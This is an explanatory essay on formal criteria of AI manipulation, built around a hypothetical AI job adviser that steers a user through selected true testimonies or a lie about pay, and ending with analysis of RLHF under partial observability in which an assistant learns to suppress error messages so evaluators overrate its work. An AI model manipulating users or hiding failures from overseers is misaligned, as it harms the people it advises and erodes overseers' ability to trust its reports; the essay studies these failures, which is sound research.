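# Truthful Information That Changes Values and Deception That Leaves Them Fixed: Testing Formal Criteria of Manipulation

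## Modelling a person as beliefs plus values

Manipulation is influence on a person that is objectionable even though nothing forces her to go along with it. People disagree about where it begins. The question is now partly technical because AI systems advise people, choose their news and keep them company, and a developer who wants a system not to manipulate its users needs a definition precise enough to test against. Many formal definitions divide a person into separate parts, including at least a belief state (the probabilities she assigns to ways the world might be) and a set of values (what she cares about for its own sake), and treat her choices as the result of both. This is a factored human model, and it suggests a simple definition of manipulation as anything that damages one of the parts.

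Two cases raise problems for that idea. In the first, an AI adviser shows a job-seeker true stories from people who regretted working long hours, and leaves out people who were glad they did. She knows that the adviser picked the stories, so she ends up believing nothing false. But she now cares less about money, and she takes the job on which the adviser earns a commission. In the second, the adviser tells her that the better-paid job pays half of what it really pays. She takes the same job as in the first case, but her values are unchanged. A definition of manipulation can therefore miss the first case if it requires false beliefs, or the second if it requires changed values.

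### Beliefs, values and choice

The distinction between beliefs and values is old. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, motivate it with the choice of a university course. In their example, the choice depends on what a person thinks each option will bring about and how she rates those consequences, so a theory of her preferences needs her beliefs, her values and a rule for combining them.

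Write b for the belief state and θ for the values. For each way s that the world might be, b(s) is the probability she gives it, and R_θ(s, a) is the reward, a number for how good action a turns out in s by the lights of someone with values θ. She picks the action with the highest expected reward:

Σ b(s) × R_θ(s, a), summed over all s.

In an invented example, a user named Mara cares about pay, with weight w = 0.7, and free time, with weight 1 − w = 0.3. Job A has pay 8 and free time 2, so it scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. Job B has pay 4 and free time 7, so it scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.9. Mara therefore prefers job A.

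A change in either Mara's values or her beliefs can reverse that preference. If w falls below 5/9, about 0.56, B scores higher. If w stays at 0.7 but she comes to suspect, falsely, that A pays only 4, A's expected score drops by 2.8 times the probability she gives to that claim. B overtakes A once that probability passes about 0.46, so a falsehood can change her choice without her being certain of it.

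*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this model with some noise added. The person is an evaluator who compares two runs of an AI assistant, such as one that installs software, without seeing everything the assistant did. She forms a belief B(s | o) about the full sequence of events from her observations o, and uses it to calculate the expected return (total reward) of each run. She then prefers one run to the other with probability σ(β × the difference in expected return), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how reliably she chooses the option that looks better to her. With β = 1, Mara's lead of 1.3 for job A would make her choose it about 79% of the time. Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not choose like this, and consider the assumption optimistic. The evaluator's reward function never changes,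 which is what matters for the two cases. If the assistant hides the error message from a failed installation and she takes a clean screen for success, she rates the run too highly only because her belief is wrong.

Empirical research has also used a similar division. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. It treated an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it made a person's beliefs about reality inaccurate, her value judgments inauthentic or her actions misaligned with her values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to think that the site is degraded scrubland when it holds endangered species. Or she might understand the ecology correctly but, under pressure she does not notice, adopt the view that economic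 needs should override it. Even if her beliefs are accurate and her value judgments authentic, a public comment that the assistant drafts for her could misstate her position.

The forest example cleanly separates a false belief from a skewed judgment. The scheme compares a value judgment with values the person still has, which suits cases where pressure has led someone away from what she cares about. It helps less when her values themselves have changed, because the judgment could then be compared with either the old values or the new ones.

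### A model in which values can move

AI researchers usually model repeated choice as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward function R that scores every step. The decision-maker, here the AI, looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected sum of rewards. If the AI serves a person, R represents what she wants. An MDP has only one R, and the AI's actions cannot change it.

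Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that a person's values are fixed in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is the tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where Θ is the set of possible θ and R_θ is now a family of reward functions, one for each θ. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and the next θ given the current state, the current θ and the AI's action. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and the same step can receive a high reward under her old values but a low one under her new values.

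The first example that Carroll and colleagues formalise as a DR-MDP is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores that action at −100, but once it has made him a believer, he scores it at 100. No policy is best by both reward functions, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either function. Carroll and colleagues pair this with an example that has the same structure and numbers, in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman, Diana, to work out. She hates the nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people who would side with the initial Bob would side with the energised Diana. If so, a DR-MDP alone does not settle which influence is acceptable, which should concern anyone hoping to identify manipulation from the size and direction of a change in θ.

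θ covers more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe it as the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how she evaluates a step, including her beliefs and emotions. They define it this broadly for a practical reason. They take a person's reward function to be whatever the best available reward-learning method would output if someone ran it on her today, and such methods mix up preferences with beliefs and emotions. They may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who clicks on clickbait wants more of it.

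In Appendix A.3 they leave open whether a change of belief should count as a change of reward. They are inclined to think it would be strange to speak of a changed reward function when only a belief about the world has changed. But the formalism does not enforce this distinction, and any belief that the learning method cannot separate out ends up inside θ. One can instead put beliefs into the state and keep θ for the rest. They point out that one must then decide how to score outcomes, for example by the beliefs the person holds or by how she would rate the outcome if her beliefs were correct. Under the first rule, an AI could raise its score by misleading her.

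On the wide reading of θ, a lie about job A's pay changes Mara's θ because it changes how she evaluates taking A, so the lie and the stories of regret are the same kind of event. On the narrow reading, only the stories change θ. The narrow reading distinguishes the two, so here Mara's θ is just her weight w, and her beliefs about what the jobs pay belong to b.

### Three changes that look alike from outside

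Suppose an observer sees only that Mara used to prefer A and now prefers B. At least three different things could have happened.

Mara may have a new derived preference, one that follows from her values plus her beliefs and so can change when only her beliefs do. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff give the example of a shopper who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and who may well stop if she no longer believes it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. True information can also change a derived preference. If job A's pay really did fall to 4, Mara would switch to B, and nobody would have wronged her. A change is derived if it depends on what she believes about the facts, so that restoring her old beliefs would restore her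 old preference.

Classical decision theory holds that extrinsic (derived) preferences change only when beliefs change and that intrinsic preferences do not change at all, according to *Preference Change*, a paper that disputes this view. Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, shows how this works. When a person learns that a proposition is true, she shifts probability among possible worlds, which changes the value she puts on anything less specific than a whole world but not the value she puts on each fully specified world.

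Or Mara may have discovered something about herself. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this with the standard problem of a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. The payout parameters, θ, are drawn at random once at the start. The person does not know θ and learns about it by pulling arms and seeing how rewarding each one is, much as someone tries several arrangements of a desk before finding one she likes. Her choices can therefore change without any change in her values. A robot that assumes she already knows what she likes can do harm in this model. If she always picks the arm that has looked best so far and the robot repeats her most frequent choice, then in some problems the two have a real chance of getting stuck on an inferior arm for good. A better robot exposes her to options she would not have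 tried. This influences her, but it seems benign because there is a fact about what she likes and the robot helps her find it.

Self-discovery is also a change of belief, but the belief is about θ. It differs from a change in θ in what it implies about the past. If Mara's weight on pay was always 0.4 and she only thought it was 0.7, then preferring A was a mistake from the start, since by her real values A was worth 4.4 and B 5.8. If her weight was 0.7 and has since moved to 0.4, preferring A was right at the time. Anyone selling something has a reason to call a value change a discovery, but Mara behaves identically in both cases, and whether any data could distinguish them is a hard measurement question.

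The remaining case is value change proper, a change in θ itself. It is easy to confuse with a derived change because evidence can cause both. One way to separate them is to ask whether the evidence works through something Mara already valued. News of a pay cut does, because she wants pay and A now offers less of it. The stories of regret need not contain any new facts about either job. They change how much an hour of her own time matters to her, and she would still rank A and B differently from before even if she were told every fact about both jobs.

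Not everyone accepts that values change in this way. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences together with changing information, chiefly about prices and income, can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. Similarly, one could say that Mara always wanted some deeper good, perhaps a life she would not regret, and learned from the stories which job supplies it. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff doubt that this strategy always works, because models in which only beliefs change are subject to fairly strong constraints. They also note that people outgrow childhood pleasures, and that it would be odd to say only their opinions about those pleasures have changed. Redescribing Mara's change as one of belief would not help much anyway, because none of her beliefs about the jobs became false, and a test for false beliefs would still find nothing.

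An older reason why value change fits awkwardly in the group comes from a view that philosophers trace to David Hume. On this view, a preference is open to rational criticism only if it is inconsistent with other preferences or derives from them through beliefs, and in the second case the criticism is really of a false belief. Mara's preference after the lie can be criticised in this second way, but her preference after the stories can't be. The adviser may still have done something wrong in showing her the stories, because Hume's view concerns whether a preference is in error, and an influence can be objectionable without producing an error. But the objection has to rest on something other than the state of mind she ends up in.

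### Mara's case in three versions

The adviser, an AI system, earns a commission if Mara takes job B. Left alone, she takes A.

In the selected-truth case, the adviser shows her true testimonies from people who regretted long hours. She knows the adviser picked them and allows for this, so she forms no false belief about how common such regret is. The testimonies still lower w from 0.7 to 0.4, and she takes B. The selection changed her choice, because a balanced set would have lowered w only to 0.6, and she would have kept A, which would have scored 5.6 to B's 5.2.

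In the false-statement case, the adviser tells her that job A pays 4. She believes it, scores A at 3.4 and takes B. Her w is still 0.7. This is deception in the usual sense of intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share.

In the balanced-truth case, included for comparison, a second user faces the same jobs, also starts at 0.7, and sees all the testimonies, both glad and regretful. She weighs them differently than Mara would have, moves to 0.5 and takes B.

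| Situation | w | Score of A, as she sees it | Score of B | Choice | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, no advice | 0.7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | A | – |
| Mara, selected-truth case | 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.8 | B | flag |
| Mara, had she seen balanced testimonies | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 | A | – |
| Mara, false-statement case | 0.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 | B | flag |
| Second user, balanced-truth case | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | B | permit |

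A criterion of manipulation passes if it flags the selected-truth and false-statement cases and permits the balanced-truth case. Without the last requirement, a rule against all influence would pass. Carroll and colleagues observe that beneficial influence may be the main point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot, so forbidding an AI to change anyone's values, even fairly, would sacrifice a great deal. In the balanced-truth case, the second user had all the evidence, was not misled, and drew her own conclusion.

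The balanced-truth case is also uncomfortably similar to the selected-truth case. In both, true testimony lowers a user's weight on pay and switches her from A to B. The weight falls by 0.3 in the selected-truth case and by 0.2 in the balanced-truth case, but these numbers are invented, so they can't justify a threshold between the two. A more impressionable reader of the full set might well have moved by 0.3 too.

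## How true but selected evidence changes what a person values

In the selected-truth case, the adviser's selection might change Mara's beliefs about the jobs, or it might change what she cares about. Economists have studied the effect on beliefs in detail and have shown how much an honest selector can achieve without changing anyone's values.

### Moving a rational listener with the truth

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask whether a person can change a rational listener's action when she knows that he chose her information to suit himself. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants just verdicts. The judge gets utility 1 for convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent and 0 for a mistake, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can influence the judge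 only through how he designs the investigation, for instance by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. He must then report the full outcome truthfully to the judge, who knows how he designed it.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she convicts only the guilty, who are 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. When the result points to guilt, the judge puts the chance of guilt at exactly one half and convicts, since the model breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. She therefore convicts 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent.

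The prosecutor can do this because Bayes's rule constrains only the average of the judge's beliefs. After the investigation, her probability of guilt is 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in the other 60%, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, her starting point. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, so any spread of beliefs with the right average can be produced by some honest investigation. Lowering the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0 doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because she was going to acquit anyway, and it lets him raise her belief to 0.5 in the other cases. If the share of guilty defendants, μ, is below one half, he can get a conviction rate of up to 2μ.

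The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Out of 100 defendants, she correctly acquits 40 and correctly convicts 30, so she is right 70 times, as often as if she had acquitted everyone. A perfect investigation would have made her right every time.

The same arithmetic applies to Mara. Suppose there is a 20% chance that job A's pay will fall to 4. She still prefers A, by 5.64 to 4.9, and would switch to B only if that chance reached about 46%. An adviser could recommend an honest check of the employer's finances that raises an alarm whenever a cut is coming and sometimes when it isn't. If the adviser tunes the check well, it can raise the alarm about 43% of the time, and each alarm will raise her estimate of the chance of a cut just enough to move her to B.

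Her weight on pay is 0.7 throughout because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot affect the listener's payoffs. Their result therefore concerns how far truthful selection can move her beliefs with θ held fixed.

### When silence gives the selector away

The prosecutor chooses his investigation before he knows what it will find, whereas Mara's adviser already has the testimonies and picks among them. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each modelled a sender like the adviser, who cannot lie but can leave things out. A listener who understands the sender's position can treat silence as bad news.

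In an invented example, the adviser holds a verified satisfaction score for job B, equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and can either show it or keep quiet. If Mara took silence to mean an average score of 5.5, an adviser with a 6 or higher would show it. Silence would then mean a score from 1 to 5, which averages 3, so an adviser with a 4 or 5 would want to show it too. Repeating this reasoning rules out every score but 1. Economists call this unravelling, and when it is complete, the adviser gains nothing from being able to withhold the score.

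Mara can draw a similar inference from the testimonies. Suppose she knows that the adviser holds 20 of them, each either glad or regretful, and it shows her 6 regretful ones. It would have shown a seventh if it had one, so she concludes that the other 14 are glad. She now knows exactly how common regret is among the 20, even though she has read only regretful testimonies. The selected-truth case can therefore involve a one-sided selection without any false belief about how common regret is.

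Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result still holds when the sender can hide evidence. If the prosecutor saw the outcome privately and could conceal part of it, but could send only verifiable messages, the possible equilibrium outcomes would be the same. Kamenica (2019) describes the equivalent version, in which the sender publicly chooses how much he will privately learn and then decides how much to reveal. A selector facing a sceptical listener therefore gains by controlling which evidence is produced. For Mara's adviser, that would mean choosing which former employees to interview, since choosing which interviews to pass on would achieve nothing.

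Real listeners often lack what unravelling requires. Mara has to know how much evidence the adviser holds, because she can't infer much from not seeing a seventh testimony if it might have found only six. She also has to know which way the adviser leans. Someone who has never heard of the commission has no reason to be suspicious when no glad workers appear. Finally, she has to do the reasoning, which took several steps even with a single score. A user who asks an assistant dozens of questions a day probably won't reason through each answer that way.

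Describing her beliefs is also difficult. In a forum post also called *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist new to AI alignment suggested using Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to think about persuasive AI. A commenter expected that defining the set of possible world states would be practically impossible in most cases.

The basic model also assumes that both sides start from the same prior probabilities. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara give the example of a politician who designs a policy experiment to make a bureaucrat work harder. No experiment helps her if the two share a prior, because the bureaucrat's effort rises less and less steeply with his expectations. An experiment may help her when their priors differ.

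Other changes to the model make persuasion harder. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor, unlike the judge, doesn't know how common guilt is. Robertson makes the judge loss-averse and finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates that aversion. A sender may also struggle to convince people that he reports honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that he does, and can point to a US Supreme Court ruling that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes that assumption. Its reports follow the official rule only with some probability, and otherwise contain whatever the sender likes. An assistant whose rule for selecting evidence nobody audits looks more like this sender than like the prosecutor.

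Mara correctly discounted for the selection of the evidence, and she still came to put less weight on pay. Her case differs from that of a listener who fails to discount and is misled by true statements into a false belief, such as that most people regret long hours.

### Making a reason salient

When a strict Bayesian learns something, she revises her probabilities but never her fundamental utilities. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares this with looser models. One also lets a person's prior beliefs change. The loosest, which Bradley calls generalised conditioning, lets her fundamental desires change as well. If Mara's weight on pay is fundamental, only a model of that kind allows it to fall.

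A theory of value change should also explain why desires change. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose that people judge options by only some of their properties, the "motivationally salient" ones, which make up a set M. Each person also has a fixed weighing relation that ranks combinations of properties. She prefers option x to option y if this relation ranks the salient properties of x above those of y. Her preferences can therefore change when M changes.

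In their example, someone choosing a cake ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. When both properties are salient, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy, but when she is thinking only about sweetness, she prefers the sweet one. Her preference changes even though she has learned nothing about either cake and her weighing relation is the same as before.

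Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, give a numerical version. Each option has a location on several dimensions, and its utility is a sum over the salient set S:

u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), summed over the dimensions j in S.

Here v_j is the value the person gives to a location on dimension j, regardless of what else is salient. The formula follows from two conditions if at least three dimensions matter to the person when they are salient. The first condition is that the person is indifferent between options that match on every salient dimension. The second is, roughly, that making new dimensions salient can't keep reversing a preference unless the options differ on one of them.

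Mara's case, as first described, does not quite fit this model. Pay lost only part of its weight with her, whereas in Dietrich and List's model a dimension is either salient or not. If pay and free time are both salient from the start, with their original values, A scores 6.2 and B scores 4.9, and the testimonies cannot change her choice by making either dimension salient. But suppose the stories are about friendships that withered, and she had never considered friendship when comparing the jobs. Give friendship a value of 0 in job A and 2 in job B. B now scores 6.9 and A still scores 6.2. An observer who tried to explain her choice with only pay and free time would report that her weight on pay had fallen below 5/9. So what looks like a shift in weights could be the effect of an additional reason.

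On this account, Mara's values have changed if θ describes how she scores jobs, but not if it describes the weighing relation, which Dietrich and List suggest can be read as a stable preference over options as she perceives them. A developer writing a reward function for Mara would normally define it over jobs, so her values have changed in the sense that matters for the selected-truth case.

One could try to explain Mara's change in strictly Bayesian terms by describing the jobs in finer detail and saying that she merely learned which detailed version she would get. Dietrich and List think this works sometimes but not in general. A Bayesian must already have given some probability to every relevant possibility, so she can't come to consider something that had never occurred to her. People fighting an addiction avoid bars for fear that the wine will look more attractive once they are inside,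 but a Bayesian would have no reason to do this, because she must be consistent over time. Finally, what a Bayesian learns rules possibilities out for good, so representing someone whose preferences flip back and forth with the setting would require an enormous list of possibilities.

They also give cases in which the person already knew the facts. A person who grows rich may stop caring how a policy affects the poor while still remembering everything he knew about poverty. A casual wine drinker may know about a wine's acidity and oak without being moved by them. Mara, too, surely knew that long hours are bad for friendships.

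Political scientists treat this kind of influence as manipulation. William Riker used the word "heresthetics" for the art of winning by getting voters to see an issue along different dimensions. A politician can do this well without saying anything false. Dietrich and List offer their model as an account of heresthetics.

The weak point of the theory is salience. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property one of the selected ones. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue. A theorist could say that the only selected property is the colour of the cup and still predict your choice. Schwarz suggests defining the selected properties as whatever reasons lie behind the preference, but then it is unclear what attention has to do with selection.

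Dietrich and List partly answer this by showing that even modest extra assumptions make the theory testable. For instance, if at most three properties can be salient at once, a person can sort options into no more than eight levels. But we can't tell from the woman's final choice alone whether the adviser made friendship salient or she was reconsidering her life anyway, so we need a separate measure of salience.

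### Acquaintance and transformation

Mara might also change by living through something. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what the experience is like, which she could not have known otherwise, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Falling in love for the first time is both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry.

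Paul's example of the epistemic kind is tasting durian fruit. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, other people's reports don't convey what it tastes like or how you will value it. If so, no set of testimonies can show Mara what free evenings would be like for her. The adviser would have to arrange a sample, such as a trial week in job B, and could pick a week when the work was light and the team was cheerful. Everything she experienced would be real, but she would have no week in job A to compare it with.

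In the factored model, the trial week changes her belief about how rewarding an outcome is for someone with her θ. The gambler in Chan and colleagues' bandit learns about his own payouts in the same way. A strict Bayesian could change her belief like this if she already had probabilities for how free evenings might feel, and she would allow for how the week was chosen. Paul doubts that people start with such probabilities. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which Paul grants that people can rationally decide to have a first child. But she claims they can't make an informed decision by imagining what it will be like, putting values on what they imagine and working out their preferences from those values.

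Personal transformation changes θ directly, as an action in a DR-MDP can. A strict Bayesian can assign a probability to this change happening to her, but she can't undergo it and remain a strict Bayesian, because nothing she learns alters her initial utilities. An adviser that used this route would select experiences as well as facts. It might truthfully tell Mara about a month of volunteering at a hospice and never mention the management course that starts on the same day.

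People who can foresee a transformation have to decide which of their preferences to consult. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational decision should rest only on the preferences someone has beforehand or also consider later ones. Avoiding the experience doesn't remove this problem. Rushton observes that someone who decides in their early twenties never to risk such an experience will still be a different person by middle age. Mara's values, for example, might drift after five years of long hours in job A, even without an adviser.

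Reading six sad stories is probably not a transformative experience for most people, so salience seems the better explanation of the selected-truth case. A year of daily conversation with an AI companion might be transformative. Persuasion experiments can show that a message influenced people without showing which of these mechanisms was responsible.

### The view that tastes never changed

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, would deny that Mara's values changed. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. They admit that they can't directly prove tastes are stable and shared, and ask readers to judge the claim by how much it explains.

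Stigler and Becker distinguish the goods that people buy from the things people ultimately want, which each household produces for itself from goods, time and skill. For example, a person may seem to enjoy music more the more she hears. They write her utility as U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. She produces M from hours of listening and the musical skill she has built up through earlier listening. As her skill grows, she needs less time to produce the same amount of appreciation, so she consumes more of it, while the function U stays the same.

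They treat advertising similarly. A household gets g × x of what it wants from x units of a product, where g depends partly on what the household believes about the product. Advertising raises g, whether or not the belief is correct, and so lowers the effective price of what the household wants.

For Mara, this means keeping her weights at 0.7 and 0.3 but applying the 0.3 to something like time well spent, with each unit of free time yielding g units of it. Before the stories, g is 1. A scores 5.6 + 0.6g and B scores 2.8 + 2.1g, so B scores higher once g passes about 1.87. With g at 3.5, she trades pay against free time exactly as she would with w at 0.4. Any fall in her weight on pay has an equivalent rise in g, so her choices between jobs can't show which of the two changed.

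They do differ in what would count as a wrong. On Stigler and Becker's account, the question is whether g is accurate. If the stories taught Mara how to get more out of an evening, the adviser did her a favour, whatever its motives. If she only thinks she will get more out of it, she has a false belief about herself, and the adviser has misled her without saying anything false. Either way there is a fact to check, which is an attraction of the view. But the best evidence about g would be how much she enjoys her free evenings after reading the stories, and she may enjoy them more because the stories changed what she cares about, in which case it is hard to see how g differs from a taste.

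Stigler and Becker argue that behaviour can be explained without assuming that tastes change. Their argument also has to account for Dietrich and List's examples, such as the businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. He may have learned something about how long he can expect to live, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the change. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2014) reports a field experiment that randomly changed people's opportunities and measured their attitudes to risk, their competitiveness and their confidence. Individuals differed considerably at a given time, which counts against Stigler and Becker's separate claim that everyone has the same tastes, but not against their claim that each person's tastes are stable.

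Even if Stigler and Becker's theory is wrong, a remark in one of their footnotes still holds. They say that any distinction between persuasive and informative advertising must lie in its purpose or effect, because a plain fact can be highly persuasive. Their example is an offer to sell a genuine dollar bill for ten cents. Likewise, nobody could tell from the six testimonies alone whether the person passing them on was informing Mara or trying to persuade her.

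### Explanation also selects

Some people who work on AI alignment are more pessimistic and think it may be impossible to define manipulation in a way that separates it from ordinary explanation. Even an assistant with the best intentions, if it knows far more about the two jobs than Mara does, has to simplify to help her understand them. It drops irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, stresses whatever will make the picture clear, and plays down whatever would confuse her. A skilled manipulator does the same things. Requiring a speaker to tell the truth, or even the whole truth, doesn't separate the two, because he can still steer a listener through the order in which he presents the facts.

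The order of evidence can matter for people with limited attention, though a strict Bayesian reaches the same beliefs from the same evidence in any order, unless the order itself is informative. Dietrich and List allow that some properties may crowd out others, as when someone thinking about payment loses sight of the good an act does for others. If Mara reads all the regretful testimonies first, she may already be thinking about lost friendships when she reaches the glad ones, and no longer be able to get excited about a salary. The same dependence on order affects any attempt to work out what she would conclude if fully informed.

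If neither truth nor completeness separates explanation from manipulation, perhaps explanation is whatever leaves the listener with a better understanding. The pessimists see two problems with this. Understanding is hard to measure, and a developer who rewards an AI for producing it is rewarding the AI for aiming at a particular state of mind in its user, even though manipulation normally depends on the means someone uses. They still see some hope, because extreme manipulation is recognisable enough for developers to ban certain practices, and an AI whose values are close to ours would have less need to manipulate us.

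Critics have replied that this shows only that naive definitions fail. A good definition might exist but be very complicated, or "manipulation" might cover several different things that people have lumped together. Critics also object that the argument seems to make every teacher a manipulator, even though teachers aim at understanding and can test for it well enough. The reply is that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so anyone who calls it education is already relying on values. A further criticism is that better understanding isn't sufficient, because accurate information about one option can lead a person to abandon a better one, as a simple two-armed bandit problem shows.

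A more constructive suggestion comes from computer security, where it is usually safer to list what a system may do than what it may not. Developers would define explanation and permit only that. An assistant could, for example, choose the facts most useful to the user given her current beliefs and goals, without aiming at any particular conclusion. But nobody can learn everything, so the assistant needs a way to decide which truths are worth her time. Which facts are "most useful" depends on her goals, and in the selected-truth case the selected facts change those goals. The pessimists accept that explanation can be defined, but they are less sure that anyone can define a kind of explanation that involves no manipulation.

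Their best point may be their claim that understanding itself tends to make people more individualist and less respectful of traditional practices and group identities. They mostly welcome these changes in values, but people with other values can reasonably object to them. An assistant that explained everything as fairly as possible would still change what many of its users care about.

In the balanced-truth case, the second user saw every testimony, but someone chose which one she saw first, how long each one was and whether it came with a photograph. If her case is to remain the one that a good criterion permits, "even-handed" has to cover order and emphasis as well as completeness. Checking that an assistant left nothing out is fairly easy, but checking that it treated each side fairly requires some standard for how much attention each testimony deserved.

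## How false beliefs harm a person whose values stay the same

In the false-statement case, Mara's values do not change, so the harm must come from the difference between what she believes about a job and what it is really like. She chooses the job based on her beliefs but has to live with the real one. The harm is whatever she loses because of that difference.

### What the lie costs Mara

Let s be the real state of the world, a the job Mara takes after hearing the lie, and a* the job she would have taken without it. The lie costs her

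R_θ(s, a*) − R_θ(s, a),

which is her regret, measured by her own unchanged reward function. Her false belief affects this number only through her choice of a. Told that job A pays 4, she scores it at 3.4 and takes job B, which gives her exactly the 4.9 she expected. A would have given her 6.2, so she has lost 1.3.

A bigger lie would have done her the same harm. If the adviser had said that A pays nothing, she would have scored A at 0.6 and still lost 1.3. If it had said that A pays 7, she would have scored A at 5.5, kept it and lost nothing. She would have given up A only if the claimed salary were below about 6.1.

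The adviser could also have lied about B. If it had said that B pays 7 instead of 4, she would have scored B at 7.0, taken it and again lost 1.3. But she would have discovered that lie on her first payday, when she found that B was worth 4.9 to her. Nothing in her job at B contradicts the lie about A, so she would have to meet someone who works at A to discover it.

### An unchanged reward function and an unchanged rating

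Mara's reward is untouched in two different senses. The first concerns her reward function, which still gives 6.2 to A and 4.9 to B when the facts are right. (This assumes the narrow reading of θ, which leaves out her beliefs.)

Second, her reports may not reveal the lie. If a researcher asks how satisfied she is with job B, her answer will show no sign of it, because the job is what she expected. If the adviser's developer asks her to rate the advice, she may well praise it. She believes it saved her from a job worth 3.4 and left her 1.5 better off, when it actually left her 1.3 worse off. An honest adviser that confirmed A's salary would have changed nothing, so she might have rated it lower.

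Her reward function stays the same, so we can calculate the size of the harm, but the developer sees the rating instead of this number.

### Training on what evaluators can see

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare examples of the assistant's behaviour, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and developers then train the assistant to score well on it. Lang and colleagues study RLHF under partial observability, when the evaluator sees only part of what the assistant did.

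Let G be the true return of a sequence of events and G_obs the return the evaluator expects given what she saw. Standard RLHF assumes she saw everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G. If there are unlimited comparisons and each state always produces the same observation, RLHF selects the policy with the highest average G_obs.

When G_obs is above G, the evaluator has overestimated the assistant, and when it is below G, she has underestimated it. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy:

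- Deceptive inflation: the policy increases her average overestimation and also looks better to her.
- Overjustification: the policy reduces her average underestimation but has a lower true return.

Overjustification is the less familiar of the two. In their illustration, a PhD student spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed afterward, but the meeting leaves no time to plan what to do next.

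Their main result says that when RLHF goes wrong, it goes wrong in one of these ways. Take a policy that is best according to RLHF but not in truth, and compare it with one that is best in truth but not according to RLHF. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. One can see why from the identity

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation,

where each term is an average. The RLHF policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true one, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true return is overjustification.

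In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 to the evaluator. CUDA adds 10 if the installation succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages. If this hides a failure, the evaluator loses a further r because she dislikes having errors hidden. Suppose r is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

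The evaluator reads only the log. If the drivers appear in it but CUDA does not, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, and that it hid a failure, for a return of −5. Her expected return is therefore −2. An openly reported failure has a return of −4, so she prefers a log that omits the failure to one that reports it honestly.

| Plan | True average return | Average return as the evaluator sees it |
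|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the assistant to suppress errors. It would train the assistant to log them honestly only if the evaluator's suspicion of a silent log rose above 5/(5 + r), here about 83%. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the assistant switched between suppressing errors and logging them at exactly the threshold the theory predicted.

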